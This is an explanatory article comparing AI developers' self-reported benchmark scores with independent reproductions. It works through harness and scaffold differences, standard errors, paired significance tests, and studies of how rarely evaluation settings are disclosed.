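# Developer-reported and independently reproduced benchmark scores of frontier AI models

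## Benchmark scores and the people who publish them

AI developers measure their models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. A company that announces a new model publishes a table of these scores. Outside organisations then run many of the same benchmarks themselves, and their results do not always match the company's. In October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its *Model Card Addendum* reported a score of 65.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, ran the benchmark on the model 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points.

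Anthropic's 65% is a developer-reported score: the company that made the model published it. The 55% is an independent score, because a party other than the developer measured and published it. It is also a reproduced score, which means that Epoch AI repeated a measurement someone else had already reported. (The word describes the attempt. The result can still come out different, as it did here.)

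Epoch AI attributed the ten-point gap to different evaluation settings but could not say which ones, because people who run benchmarks often leave out the prompt and other details. The gap appeared even though both parties described their method as "zero-shot chain of thought", meaning that the prompt contains no worked examples and the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This early case is probably not typical. Epoch AI later compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own for eight models, one per developer, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every gap was under three points.

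### Three benchmarks

GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, drawn from a set of 448. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), its makers kept only questions that both expert annotators answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. Random guessing scores 25%. The top model on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scores 96.3%, which leaves little room to separate the best models.

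SWE-bench Verified tests programming with 500 real bug reports and change requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model edits the project's code, and the evaluator then runs tests that the model has not seen (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). OpenAI built the benchmark with the makers of the original SWE-bench. It stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 because many of the hardest problems had tests that reject correct solutions and because leading models had seen some of the problems in training (audit in OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

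FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Since a revision in June 2026, it has had 338 problems, with 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 harder ones in Tier 4. Epoch AI developed it with funding from OpenAI and keeps all but twelve of the problems private, but OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses.

### From a question to a recorded score

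Everyone who runs GPQA Diamond uses the same questions and the same four possible answers to each, but harnesses differ. A harness is the software that gives tasks to a model, collects its answers and scores them. It puts each question into a template with instructions, and Epoch AI found that every harness it looked at had its own template. The one in OpenAI's simple-evals includes instructions to think step by step and to finish with a line that reads "Answer:" and a letter. In the script that OpenAI published with its gpt-oss models, the only instruction is to answer with a letter. The harness also sets the temperature, a number that controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. The default is 0.5 in simple-evals and 1.0 in the gpt-oss script.

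Next the harness sends the text to a model variant, which is a particular version of a model, such as a preview, the released version or a version with added safeguards. Variants can share a name. Anthropic used "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" for two releases, and in its own table the original scores 59.4% on GPQA Diamond and the October upgrade scores 65.0%. The company whose servers run the model is the API provider, which may be the developer or a third party.

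The model writes out its reasoning and gives an answer. The harness then searches the output for the answer letter, usually by matching a text pattern, and records 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. On Epoch AI's harness, a correct answer in the wrong format scores 0. One older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15% over 16 runs because of formatting, ten points below random guessing. Each run's score is the average over 198 questions. With 16 runs, the score shown on a chart is the average of 3,168 recorded answers.

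Scores on programming benchmarks also depend on the scaffold, the part of the harness that provides the instructions, tools and memory handling that let the model act as an agent. The model needs a scaffold because it can't fix a bug in a large project with a single reply. In the default scaffold of Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the model takes one action at a time, such as running a command or editing a file, sees the output and a reminder of how much text it may still use, and continues until it submits its work. The choice of scaffold can change a score greatly. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one, according to OpenAI.

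Choosing a good scaffold is part of elicitation, the work an evaluator does on setup to get the best performance a model is capable of. In the same document as the 65%, Anthropic reported two scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OSWorld, a benchmark in which models operate a computer from screenshots. The model completed 14.9% of tasks with the standard limit of 15 steps, and 22% with a tuned prompt and up to 50 steps. Both scores are legitimate, but a reader comparing models needs to know which one is in the table.

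### Standard error

A score also depends on luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. Another 198 questions from that pool would give a somewhat different percentage, even with the same model and harness. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation.

For questions that a harness marks simply right or wrong, the formula is short. If p is the score as a fraction, a single answer has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent answers divides that variance by n, and the square root turns it back into the units of the score:

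standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Epoch AI measured GPT-5 at 84.5% on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. The standard error is √(0.845 × 0.155 / 198) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from roughly 79.5% to 89.5%.

A score's standard error depends heavily on the number of questions. For a model that gets half the answers right, it is about 2.2 points on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified and 7.6 points on 43 problems, the size of FrontierMath Tier 4. Running the same questions again averages out changes in a model's answers between runs, but it doesn't remove the error that comes from using a limited set of questions. Epoch AI measured a score of 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a set of 198 questions. The formula gives a standard error of 3.5 points for a single run, and the published figure after 16 runs was still about 3.

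### Who publishes scores

Developers publish scores first, in launch posts and in documents like Anthropic's. They have the earliest access to the model and know best how to run it, but they also choose which benchmarks and settings to show. Their tables usually include competitors' models, often with figures taken from the competitors' own publications. In Anthropic's table, Claude scores 78.3% on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, without worked examples, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 86.5% with four. The table labels this difference, but the two scores are still not directly comparable.

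Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects results for other benchmarks. For its own runs, it uses the open framework Inspect with documented settings, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, and publishes logs in which readers can look up individual answers. Epoch AI says philanthropic grants and donations pay for most of this work.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, says it tests them under identical conditions, but a few settings depend on the developer. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company sets the temperature at 0.6 for reasoning models unless the developer recommends another value, and it lets each of these models write as much as its developer allows. The company's Intelligence Index (version 5.0.1) combines nine evaluations and no longer includes GPQA Diamond. Vals AI, another independent evaluator, has stopped running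 that benchmark on new models because the scores have saturated, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page.

Some benchmark makers keep their own leaderboards. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, makes ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that people find easy and AI systems have found hard. It tests models on a holdout set, meaning tasks whose answers, and sometimes questions, are hidden from the developers being tested. The 2025 competition had two such sets of 120 tasks each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges that one of them carries some risk of leaking, because testing commercial models means sending the tasks to the companies' servers. ARC Prize says it does its own testing because other people's figures vary too much in task selection and prompting to compare. The SWE-bench team marks the runs it performed or checked, and its default view of SWE-bench Verified shows models that were all run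 in the same simple scaffold.

Epoch AI also makes a benchmark, FrontierMath. When it tested a Google system called the AI co-mathematician on the Tier 4 problems, Epoch staff typed in the problems and copied out the answers themselves, and the system's developers saw neither the problems nor the work in progress. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of 48 problems. The system used Google's own tools and had no limit on how much text it could generate, whereas Epoch AI's standard FrontierMath setup stops a model at a million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). A benchmark may also be owned by a different organization from the one that writes or runs it. The owner holds the rights to the tasks and decides who may see them.

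Government institutes rely on developers for access to models, sometimes before release. According to Anthropic, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before it came out, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, made its own assessment. Universities also run leaderboards, such as Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified* for AI agents.

Aggregators republish benchmark scores but don't run the benchmarks themselves. In LLM Reference's GPQA Diamond ranking, one entry comes from Epoch AI's data and another from the launch table of Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. Some entries list neither the harness nor the evaluator. Other republishers are more careful. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), for example, names Epoch AI as its source and notes that the site made only minor changes. Even a careful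 copy adds no new measurement, and five websites with the same score may all have copied it from one table.

### Mixed sources in one index

A single number can also combine scores from different sources. The Epoch Capabilities Index summarizes a model's results on many benchmarks, and its documentation lists 59 of them. Epoch AI runs 13 itself, including GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. Scores for another 32 come from outside leaderboards, such as those for ARC-AGI. For the remaining 14, Epoch AI relies on developer-reported scores, so the index is not entirely independent. Most of these 14 are older language tests like MMLU and HellaSwag, so developers' figures probably affect the results of older models more than those of current ones.

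Epoch AI also processes the scores before adding them to its index. If a model has several results on a benchmark, from different settings or API providers, Epoch AI uses the highest. It also rescales multiple-choice benchmarks so that guessing counts as zero. On GPQA Diamond, this turns 65% into about 53% and 55% into 40%, widening the Claude gap from ten points to more than thirteen. By contrast, for its indexes for particular professions, Artificial Analysis runs every component benchmark itself before combining the scores, according to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*.

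### Why a few points matter to forecasters

A forecasting question asks about a future event precisely enough that someone can later settle it, such as "Will an AI model score at least 85% on GPQA Diamond by the end of the year?" People give probabilities or bet money until the question closes. Whoever runs it then resolves it as yes or no by checking the resolution source, the publication named in the question as deciding its answer. Suppose GPT-5 had been the best model when the GPQA Diamond question closed. OpenAI's figure was 85.7% and Epoch AI's was 84.5%, so the question would resolve yes using OpenAI's figure and no using Epoch AI's. The gap of 1.2 points is less than half a standard error and amounts to between two and three of the benchmark's 198 questions. A forecaster could have judged the progress of AI perfectly and still have lost because of the choice of source. The gap can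 also be far wider, as it was for OpenAI's o3 model on FrontierMath.

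## Telling a real gap from sampling noise

When a developer's score and an independent score differ, chance alone may explain the gap. Epoch AI tested for this in its eight-model comparison on GPQA Diamond and concluded that "systematic over-estimation is rare". The data fit that conclusion but don't support it strongly, because the test would most likely have missed a developer overstating its score by three points.

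### Epoch AI's comparison

Epoch AI chose each developer's best performer among the models released between 2023 and 2025 that it had run on GPQA Diamond itself. The published scores mostly came from release papers, blog posts and model pages on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Mistral had not published a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch AI used another evaluator's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

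For each model Epoch AI ran a one-sample z-test, which divides the gap by the standard error of Epoch AI's own score:

z = (published score − Epoch AI's score) / standard error of Epoch AI's score

For GPT-5 this is (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2, or about 0.55. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in either direction. Here it is 0.59, so chance could easily produce a gap like GPT-5's. Epoch AI used the common 5% cutoff, counting a gap as statistically significant if its p-value was below 0.05.

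| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
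| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

None of the p-values comes close to 0.05. Epoch AI also found no evidence that developers had raised their scores by majority voting, where a model answers each question many times and only its most common answer counts.

### How large a gap the test can detect

At the 5% level, a gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. That threshold is 4.3 points for GPT-5, with a standard error of 2.2 points, and 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, with standard errors of 3.2. Even if OpenAI had overstated GPT-5's score by exactly 4.3 points, the gap would be significant only about half the time, because sampling noise would put the measured gap below the threshold as often as above it.

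A statistical test's power is its ability to detect a real effect. When a test has little power, a high p-value is almost no evidence that two scores agree. Epoch AI's eight p-values rule out very large discrepancies, but they can't distinguish an accurate score from one that is two or three points too high.

The ten-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is large enough for even this test to detect. With Epoch AI's standard error of about 3 points, z is about 3.3 and the p-value is about 0.001. Anthropic's own score also has a standard error, roughly 3.4 points for a single run. Including it raises the p-value to about 0.03, so luck is still an unlikely explanation. However, the eight-model comparison didn't include this model. Anthropic's entry was Claude Opus 4.1.

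### Both parties used the same questions

A second problem with the test is that a standard error like Epoch AI's includes two kinds of noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise, which is luck in the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which is variation in a model's answers between runs.

OpenAI and Epoch AI gave GPT-5 the same 198 questions. If those questions happen to suit GPT-5, both scores go up and the gap between them doesn't change, so the data noise cancels and only the prediction noise is left. Epoch AI's standard error of 2.2 points is right for predicting how GPT-5 would do on new science questions of this kind, but too large for checking whether OpenAI accurately reported the model's score on these questions.

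The algebra is short. Miller writes the score on question i as xᵢ + εᵢ, where xᵢ is the model's average score on that question over many tries and εᵢ is the luck of a particular try. If both parties test the same model in the same way, xᵢ is the same for both, so it disappears when we subtract one score from the other:

gap on question i = (xᵢ + εᵢ from the developer) − (xᵢ + εᵢ from Epoch AI) = difference between the two ε's

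Now let σ² be the average variance of ε across n questions, and suppose that the developer runs the benchmark K times and Epoch AI runs it L times. Then:

standard error of the gap = √( σ² (1/K + 1/L) / n )

This is a paired comparison, which uses the score differences on each question instead of the two overall averages. Miller recommends it for comparing two models on the same benchmark, where it removes only part of the data noise because models differ in which questions they tend to get wrong. When one model is measured twice with matching setups, pairing removes all of the data noise. If the setups don't match, the xᵢ differ between the two parties, and the test should detect this real gap.

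### A paired estimate for GPT-5

A proper paired test requires both parties' results for each question, and a published average isn't enough. But we can estimate how sensitive such a test would be from the standard errors. A single run at GPT-5's score would have a standard error of 2.57 points, while the published figure is 2.2. Assuming Epoch AI's usual 16 runs, the reduction comes from averaging out 15/16 of the variance due to prediction noise:

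prediction variance for one run = (2.57² − 2.2²) × 16/15 ≈ 1.9

The square root is about 1.4 points for one run. Averaging 16 runs divides this by four, which leaves about 0.3 points. The smallest gap that would count as significant then depends on how many times OpenAI ran the benchmark:

| Comparison for GPT-5 | Smallest significant gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Different questions for each party, both with a standard error of 2.2 | 6.1 |
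| Epoch AI's z-test | 4.3 |
| Same questions, OpenAI ran them once | 2.8 |
| Same questions, OpenAI ran them 3 times | 1.7 |
| Same questions, OpenAI ran them 16 times | 1.0 |

The actual gap was 1.2 points. It would therefore be significant if OpenAI had averaged 16 runs, but not if it had averaged three.

OpenAI's figure probably doesn't come from a single run. With 198 questions, 169 correct answers give 85.4% and 170 give 85.9%, so one run can't produce 85.7%. It takes at least three runs to get an average that rounds to that number. The same check rules out a single run for every other developer's figure in the table except Google's 86.4%, which is 171 out of 198. (A developer could also get such a figure by leaving out questions or giving partial credit, but repeated runs are the simplest explanation.)

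A paired test may change the result for Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's 69.8% must be an average over at least four runs. If Meta did four runs and Epoch AI did 16, pairing gives the gap a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the p-value for the 2.8-point gap falls from 0.32 to about 0.01. The numbers of runs are assumed, so this estimate doesn't prove that the gap is real, but it does show that Epoch AI's test could easily have missed a real gap. If the gap is real, a difference in setup could have produced it without any misreporting by Meta.

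We can't repeat this estimate for Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek R1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI's standard errors for these models match what the formula gives for a single run, and one run isn't enough to separate the two kinds of noise.

### How much scores vary between runs

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of noise directly. They gave 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode to 16 models, with two prompts and five runs for each. On average, a model got the same result, pass or fail, on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. For the median model, differences between problems accounted for about 74% of the variance in single answers. The GPT-5 estimate above implies a similar share, about 71%.

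Zhou and colleagues found that, for predicting performance on new problems, even unlimited runs would narrow a model's confidence interval by at most 23%. On a fixed set of problems, enough runs would make the error as small as one likes. They also checked the common shortcut of treating all the runs as one large set of independent answers. The resulting interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. The models ran at a low temperature of 0.3, though, and a higher one would probably increase the variation between runs.

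*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a standard deviation between reruns of about 0.3 to 1.3 points on 150 matched tasks, depending on the model. If two parties run the same tasks in the same way, their scores should usually differ by only a point or two by chance. A five-point gap on a benchmark of this size needs another explanation.

Pairing also helps when the two scores belong to different models. Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing the answers and averaging over repeated runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

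### Six of seven published scores are higher

Epoch AI tested each model separately, so it could have missed a small bias shared by many developers. The direction of the gaps gives a rough check for such a bias. This check excludes Mistral's figure, which came from another evaluator. Of the remaining seven published scores, six are higher than Epoch AI's and one is lower. On average, the seven are 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, or about two questions out of 198.

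If developers and Epoch AI were equally likely to get the higher score on each model, independently of the others, the seven comparisons would have 128 equally likely outcomes. Developers would get the higher score on at least six models in eight of those outcomes, and Epoch AI would in another eight. Chance alone would therefore produce a split at least this uneven in 16 of 128 cases, or one in eight (two-sided sign test, p = 0.125).

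That result neither strongly supports a bias nor counts against one. With only seven models, the sign test can reach significance only if all seven gaps point the same way. If developers' scores really were higher for 80% of models, all seven would come out higher only 21% of the time, so the test would miss the bias 79% of the time.

A signed-rank test, which also accounts for the sizes of the gaps, gives p = 0.03 because the only negative gap is also the smallest. This is below the cutoff, but it is weak evidence because seven models is a very small sample and people who pick a test after seeing the data can often find one that gives a significant result. An upward shift of about a point is plausible, but these data can't show whether it exists.

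If developers' scores really do tend to be higher than Epoch AI's, the cause could be Epoch AI's method rather than developers inflating their scores. For example, Epoch AI's strict rule on answer format can only lower a score. Epoch AI acknowledges that its comparison would not capture biases in its own method.

Vals AI's results on the same 198 questions, run with its own harness, suggest that this possibility deserves attention. Vals AI measured GPT-5 at 85.6%, Grok 4 at 88.1%, Llama 4 Maverick at 69.4% and the 235B version of Qwen 3 at 70.2%. All four scores are within one percentage point of the developers' figures, and three are higher than Epoch AI's. For Llama 4 Maverick, Epoch AI's 67% appears to be the outlier.

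The agreement doesn't extend to every model. Vals AI measured an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 80.8%, below Google's 86.4%, although the two figures may be for different versions. It also has two scores for Claude Opus 4.1: 76.3% with "thinking", a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers, and 70.0% without it. The first is about one point above Anthropic's 74.9% and the second about five points below, so a reader who compared the wrong setting could misjudge the gap.

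### Beyond GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI tested one model per developer on one benchmark, GPQA Diamond, and warns that the results may not hold for others. Large gaps between developers' scores and independent ones are also unlikely on GPQA Diamond. The model picks one of four letters, without tools or a scaffold, so evaluators have few choices to make, although prompts still differ. The best models have even less room for a gap, because Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for the top one and no developer could publish a score more than 3.7 points above that. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* repeats that developers' scores match independent runs, but again only for GPQA Diamond.

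The usual error bars are less reliable on benchmarks with fewer questions because they assume that the average of the answers follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks with known true scores and found that at 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The problem is most visible near 0% or 100%. If a model solved 42 of the 43 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, the usual formula would give an interval from 93% to 102%, even though no score can exceed 100%. The Wilson score interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend as one alternative, would run from about 88% to just under 100%. The usual interval is narrower, so using it would make it easy to mistake a chance gap for a real one.

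Broader comparisons have found larger gaps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites 2024 research for the claim that third-party scores are often substantially lower than developers' own. *Close, But How Close?*, last updated in March 2026, compares 194 pairs of scores across 15 benchmarks and finds that developers' scores are 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). It is a fellow's project from SPAR, an AI safety research fellowship (Donahue, 2026, *About This Project*).

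With 194 pairs, the study has far more power than one with eight. Its interval may still be too narrow, because many pairs share a developer or a benchmark and so aren't independent. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test. Even if SPAR's calculation treated the pairs as independent and needed a correction that large, the interval would still lie just above zero, so luck is probably not the main explanation for the average gap.

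But developers aren't necessarily responsible for a significant gap. According to *How We Built This*, SPAR used a language model to match the names of models and benchmarks across sources and, when the records were incomplete, to assess whether two scores came from comparable setups. An internal audit found 27 problems with the method, including a bias toward reasoning models when choosing between variants. Mismatched pairs could account for part of the five-point gap. SPAR's one example pair for GPQA Diamond, from the model MiMo-V2-Flash, differs by only 0.2 points (83.7% against 83.5%), which is closer to Epoch AI's results than to SPAR's average.

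These tests can't be run on most published scores because there is no second party's score to compare them with. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) finds that only one party has reported a score for 98.2% of the model and benchmark combinations in its collection.

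## How often published scores disagree and how little is disclosed

*Evaluation Cards*, a June 2026 study from a coalition of AI evaluation researchers, collects about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The results cover 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. About 900 of these pairs (1.8%) have scores from more than one party.

Famous models are better covered. GPT-5 has 213 results from 19 organisations, and 87% of them come from parties other than OpenAI. The collection also misses some independent scores. It lists only OpenAI as having reported a GPT-5 result on FrontierMath, although Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath itself, has also published one. The true share is therefore probably a little below 98.2%, but lowering it to 90% would take about 4,000 such omissions.

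Developers are the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, where the model acts through a scaffold, and for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks. A second measurement would be especially useful for agentic benchmarks because their scores depend heavily on the setup.

### Two rates of disagreement

When several parties have reported a score, *Evaluation Cards* calls the scores divergent if they differ by more than 5% of the metric's range. For a score out of 100, that means more than five points. The study gives two very different rates:

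| What the rate counts | Total | Divergent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-benchmark pairs with scores from more than one party | about 900 | about 65 | 7.2% |
| Metric groups (one model, one benchmark, one metric) with scores from more than one organisation | 181 | 94 | 51.9% |

The first rate counts a pair as divergent if any of its metrics diverges. The second counts each metric separately and includes it only if at least two organisations have reported it. The study presents the two as equivalent, but there are five times as many pairs as metric groups, probably because most pairs have no metric in common. For example, Stanford's evaluation suite HELM reports its scores on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro as "COT correct", which the database keeps separate from plain accuracy. Scores that two organisations report under different metrics cannot be flagged as divergent, so the first rate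 in effect counts them as agreeing.

The second rate is therefore a better guide to how often comparable scores differ. Counting by pairs gives a similar impression. At most 181 pairs share a metric, and about 65 pairs are more than five points apart, so at least a third of the comparable pairs differ by that much.

Two outside evaluators can also disagree with each other, so neither rate measures how often developers overstate their scores. Hugging Face reported an MMLU-Pro score of 20.9% for Meta's Llama 3.2, and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones.

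Mistakes in matching names can also create false disagreements. When the researchers checked samples of 200 names by hand, they found that their software had identified 98.3% of the models correctly but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. Scores may appear to conflict if the software merges two different benchmarks, and it can miss real comparisons if it splits one benchmark in two.

The five-point threshold is the same for every benchmark and ignores sampling noise, as the study acknowledges. This is a problem for small benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which AI agents do software engineering in a command-line terminal. It has only 66 tasks, according to *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a page by the data company Snorkel AI, so a difference of four tasks exceeds the threshold. Suppose a model solves about 60% of the tasks and variation between its own runs accounts for a quarter of the variance,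 roughly what Zhou and colleagues found for programming problems. Two single runs with the same setup would then differ by more than five points over a fifth of the time. On a benchmark with 10,000 questions, a four-point gap would fall below the threshold even though it is far too large to be due to chance.

The results aren't a random sample either. They come from leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers, and they overrepresent English-language benchmarks and the largest models. The 51.9% figure therefore applies only to this collection, and we shouldn't read it as the chance that a particular developer's score is off by five points. In Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond, for instance, no gap was larger than 2.8 points.

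### Missing settings

To find out why two scores differ, a reader needs to know how each party ran the test. *Evaluation Cards* checks whether results report, at a minimum, the temperature and the maximum number of tokens the model may generate, and for agentic benchmarks also the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lack at least one required setting. The token limit is missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. No agentic result includes the plan or the limits. Even a result with every required field might be hard to reproduce, because the prompt isn't one of them.

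Both a developer and a third party had reported scores for 180 of the model-benchmark pairs. For these pairs, the developers' entries had on average 0.0% of the basic fields filled in, and the third parties' entries had 16.6%.

The zero probably understates how much developers disclose. They sometimes publish settings, as OpenAI did in its gpt-oss script, but a database that collects scores from tables may miss settings published in a footnote or a code repository. The safer conclusion is that developers' scores usually circulate without their settings. Third parties do only somewhat better, leaving about five-sixths of the same fields empty.

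The study also found that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for, such as its goals and known limitations. This low median reflects how few benchmarks have a documentation card more than how well their makers documented them. The researchers had matched a card to only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark has none. MMLU-Pro, which does have a card, has 26 of the 28 fields filled.

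The run data in *Evaluation Cards* comes from a shared repository described in *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026). The repository's standard format for recording results has fields for who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the generation settings, and the scores. Contributors can also attach the model's answer to each question.

One of the fields is the inference platform, which corresponds to the API provider. It is blank or marked "unknown" in 98% of the repository's rows. A few large sources supply most of the rows, so Batzner and colleagues also averaged across the repository's 31 evaluation formats, giving each the same weight. By this measure, the platform is recorded 27% of the time, and the temperature and token limit are each recorded 23% of the time, because small sources tend to keep better records than large ones. A reader who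 suspects that a provider's servers lowered a score usually can't find out which provider was used.

### Comparison scores in 40 technical reports

*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, November 2026) examines how developers obtain the scores they compare their own models with. It covers 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Türkoğlu drew a random sample, proportional by year of publication, from the 64 eligible reports that a widely used Hugging Face software library links to.

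Only eight of the 40 reports reran all the comparison models under the same setup. Another 22 copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports, and the coding is unclear for the remaining ten. Of the 40 reports, eight included some third-party evaluation.

Practice may be improving. Four of the ten reports from 2025 reran every comparison model, up from four of the 28 from earlier years. But neither of the two from 2026 did, and these numbers are too small to establish a trend.

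Two language models coded every report, and a third settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that the passages they quoted exist, but no human has checked whether they understood those passages correctly. The two coders agreed on copied scores in 82% of reports and on reruns in 85%, so the counts could be off by a few. The sample excludes both closed models, such as GPT-5, and open models without a linked paper, which are probably the least well documented.

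Developers sometimes have good reason to copy a rival's published score instead of rerunning the rival's model. Rerunning gives every model in the table the same test, but the developer may know little about how to get the best from the rival's model. A copied score reflects the rival's own elicitation, though using it mixes setups in one table. Sometimes the developer has to copy because it has no access to the model. In either case, readers need to know which scores the developer measured and which it copied.

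### Developers' scores for rival models

If a developer tests a rival's model itself, the result counts as independent. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) likewise labels such results third-party. It reviewed 248 sources published after a model's release, and 20 of them come from developers that reported on both their own and other companies' models. But a competitor is hardly neutral, since a low score for the rival makes its own model look better.

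Two developers' figures for the same models appear side by side in R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026), which covers an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. OpenAI published scores for three of Anthropic's Claude models when it announced GPT-5.6, and Anthropic had its own:

| Model | OpenAI's figure (%) | Anthropic's figure (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 84.3 | 88.0 | −3.7 |
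| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4 | 84.3 | −0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 82.7 | −3.8 |

OpenAI's figure is lower for all three. OpenAI reports 88.8% for its own GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 4.5 points above OpenAI's figure for Claude Mythos 5 but only 0.8 points above Anthropic's.

This pattern isn't good evidence that OpenAI treated Claude unfairly. Anthropic used the mini-SWE-agent harness, and a different setup could explain the gaps. Outside evaluators with no stake in the result can also get lower scores than a developer. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 85.8%, using the same Terminus 2 scaffold as for the two models ranked above it. Sol's score is three points below OpenAI's own figure, a gap nearly as large as those for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. A simple explanation for all of these gaps is that developers put more work into elicitation for their own models.

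The gap is smaller in an example from Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Anthropic's table lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57.9% and Artificial Analysis measured 60% in its own run. The 2.1-point difference equals between one and two of the 66 tasks. Under the assumptions used above, the standard error of the gap between two single runs would be about four points, so there is no reason to think Anthropic understated its rival's score.

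Even so, a gap of this size can change a ranking. The top three models in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0* results are Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. If one company measured its own model and copied or roughly reproduced the scores of the other two, the order could easily depend on which company made the table.

A table of rivals' scores also has to give the benchmark version. OpenAI reports 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while the Terminal-Bench site lists 34.4% for the model on version 3.0. Version 4.0 then removed eight of the 74 tasks in version 3.0 and revised 20 others. The site lists each model with the agent tool it ran in, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code.

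### Why developers disclose so little

Developers may omit settings for innocent reasons. A launch table has room for a number and perhaps a footnote, and few readers ask for the token limit. Different teams may run different benchmarks without keeping a common record. Running every competitor's model is expensive, and fully describing an agent's scaffold can take many pages.

A developer may leave out its settings because vague reporting helps it present its model well. Readers then can't tell whether it gave its own model more attempts or a better scaffold than it gave rival models. A developer may also regard its scaffold as a trade secret and withhold the details even when the score is accurate.

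Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models, and found support for both kinds of explanation. Some described a shortage of staff and of good evaluation methods. One said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies had stopped reporting environmental costs to avoid looking bad. Developers had often reported these costs before late 2023, so a lack of methods can't entirely explain why they stopped.

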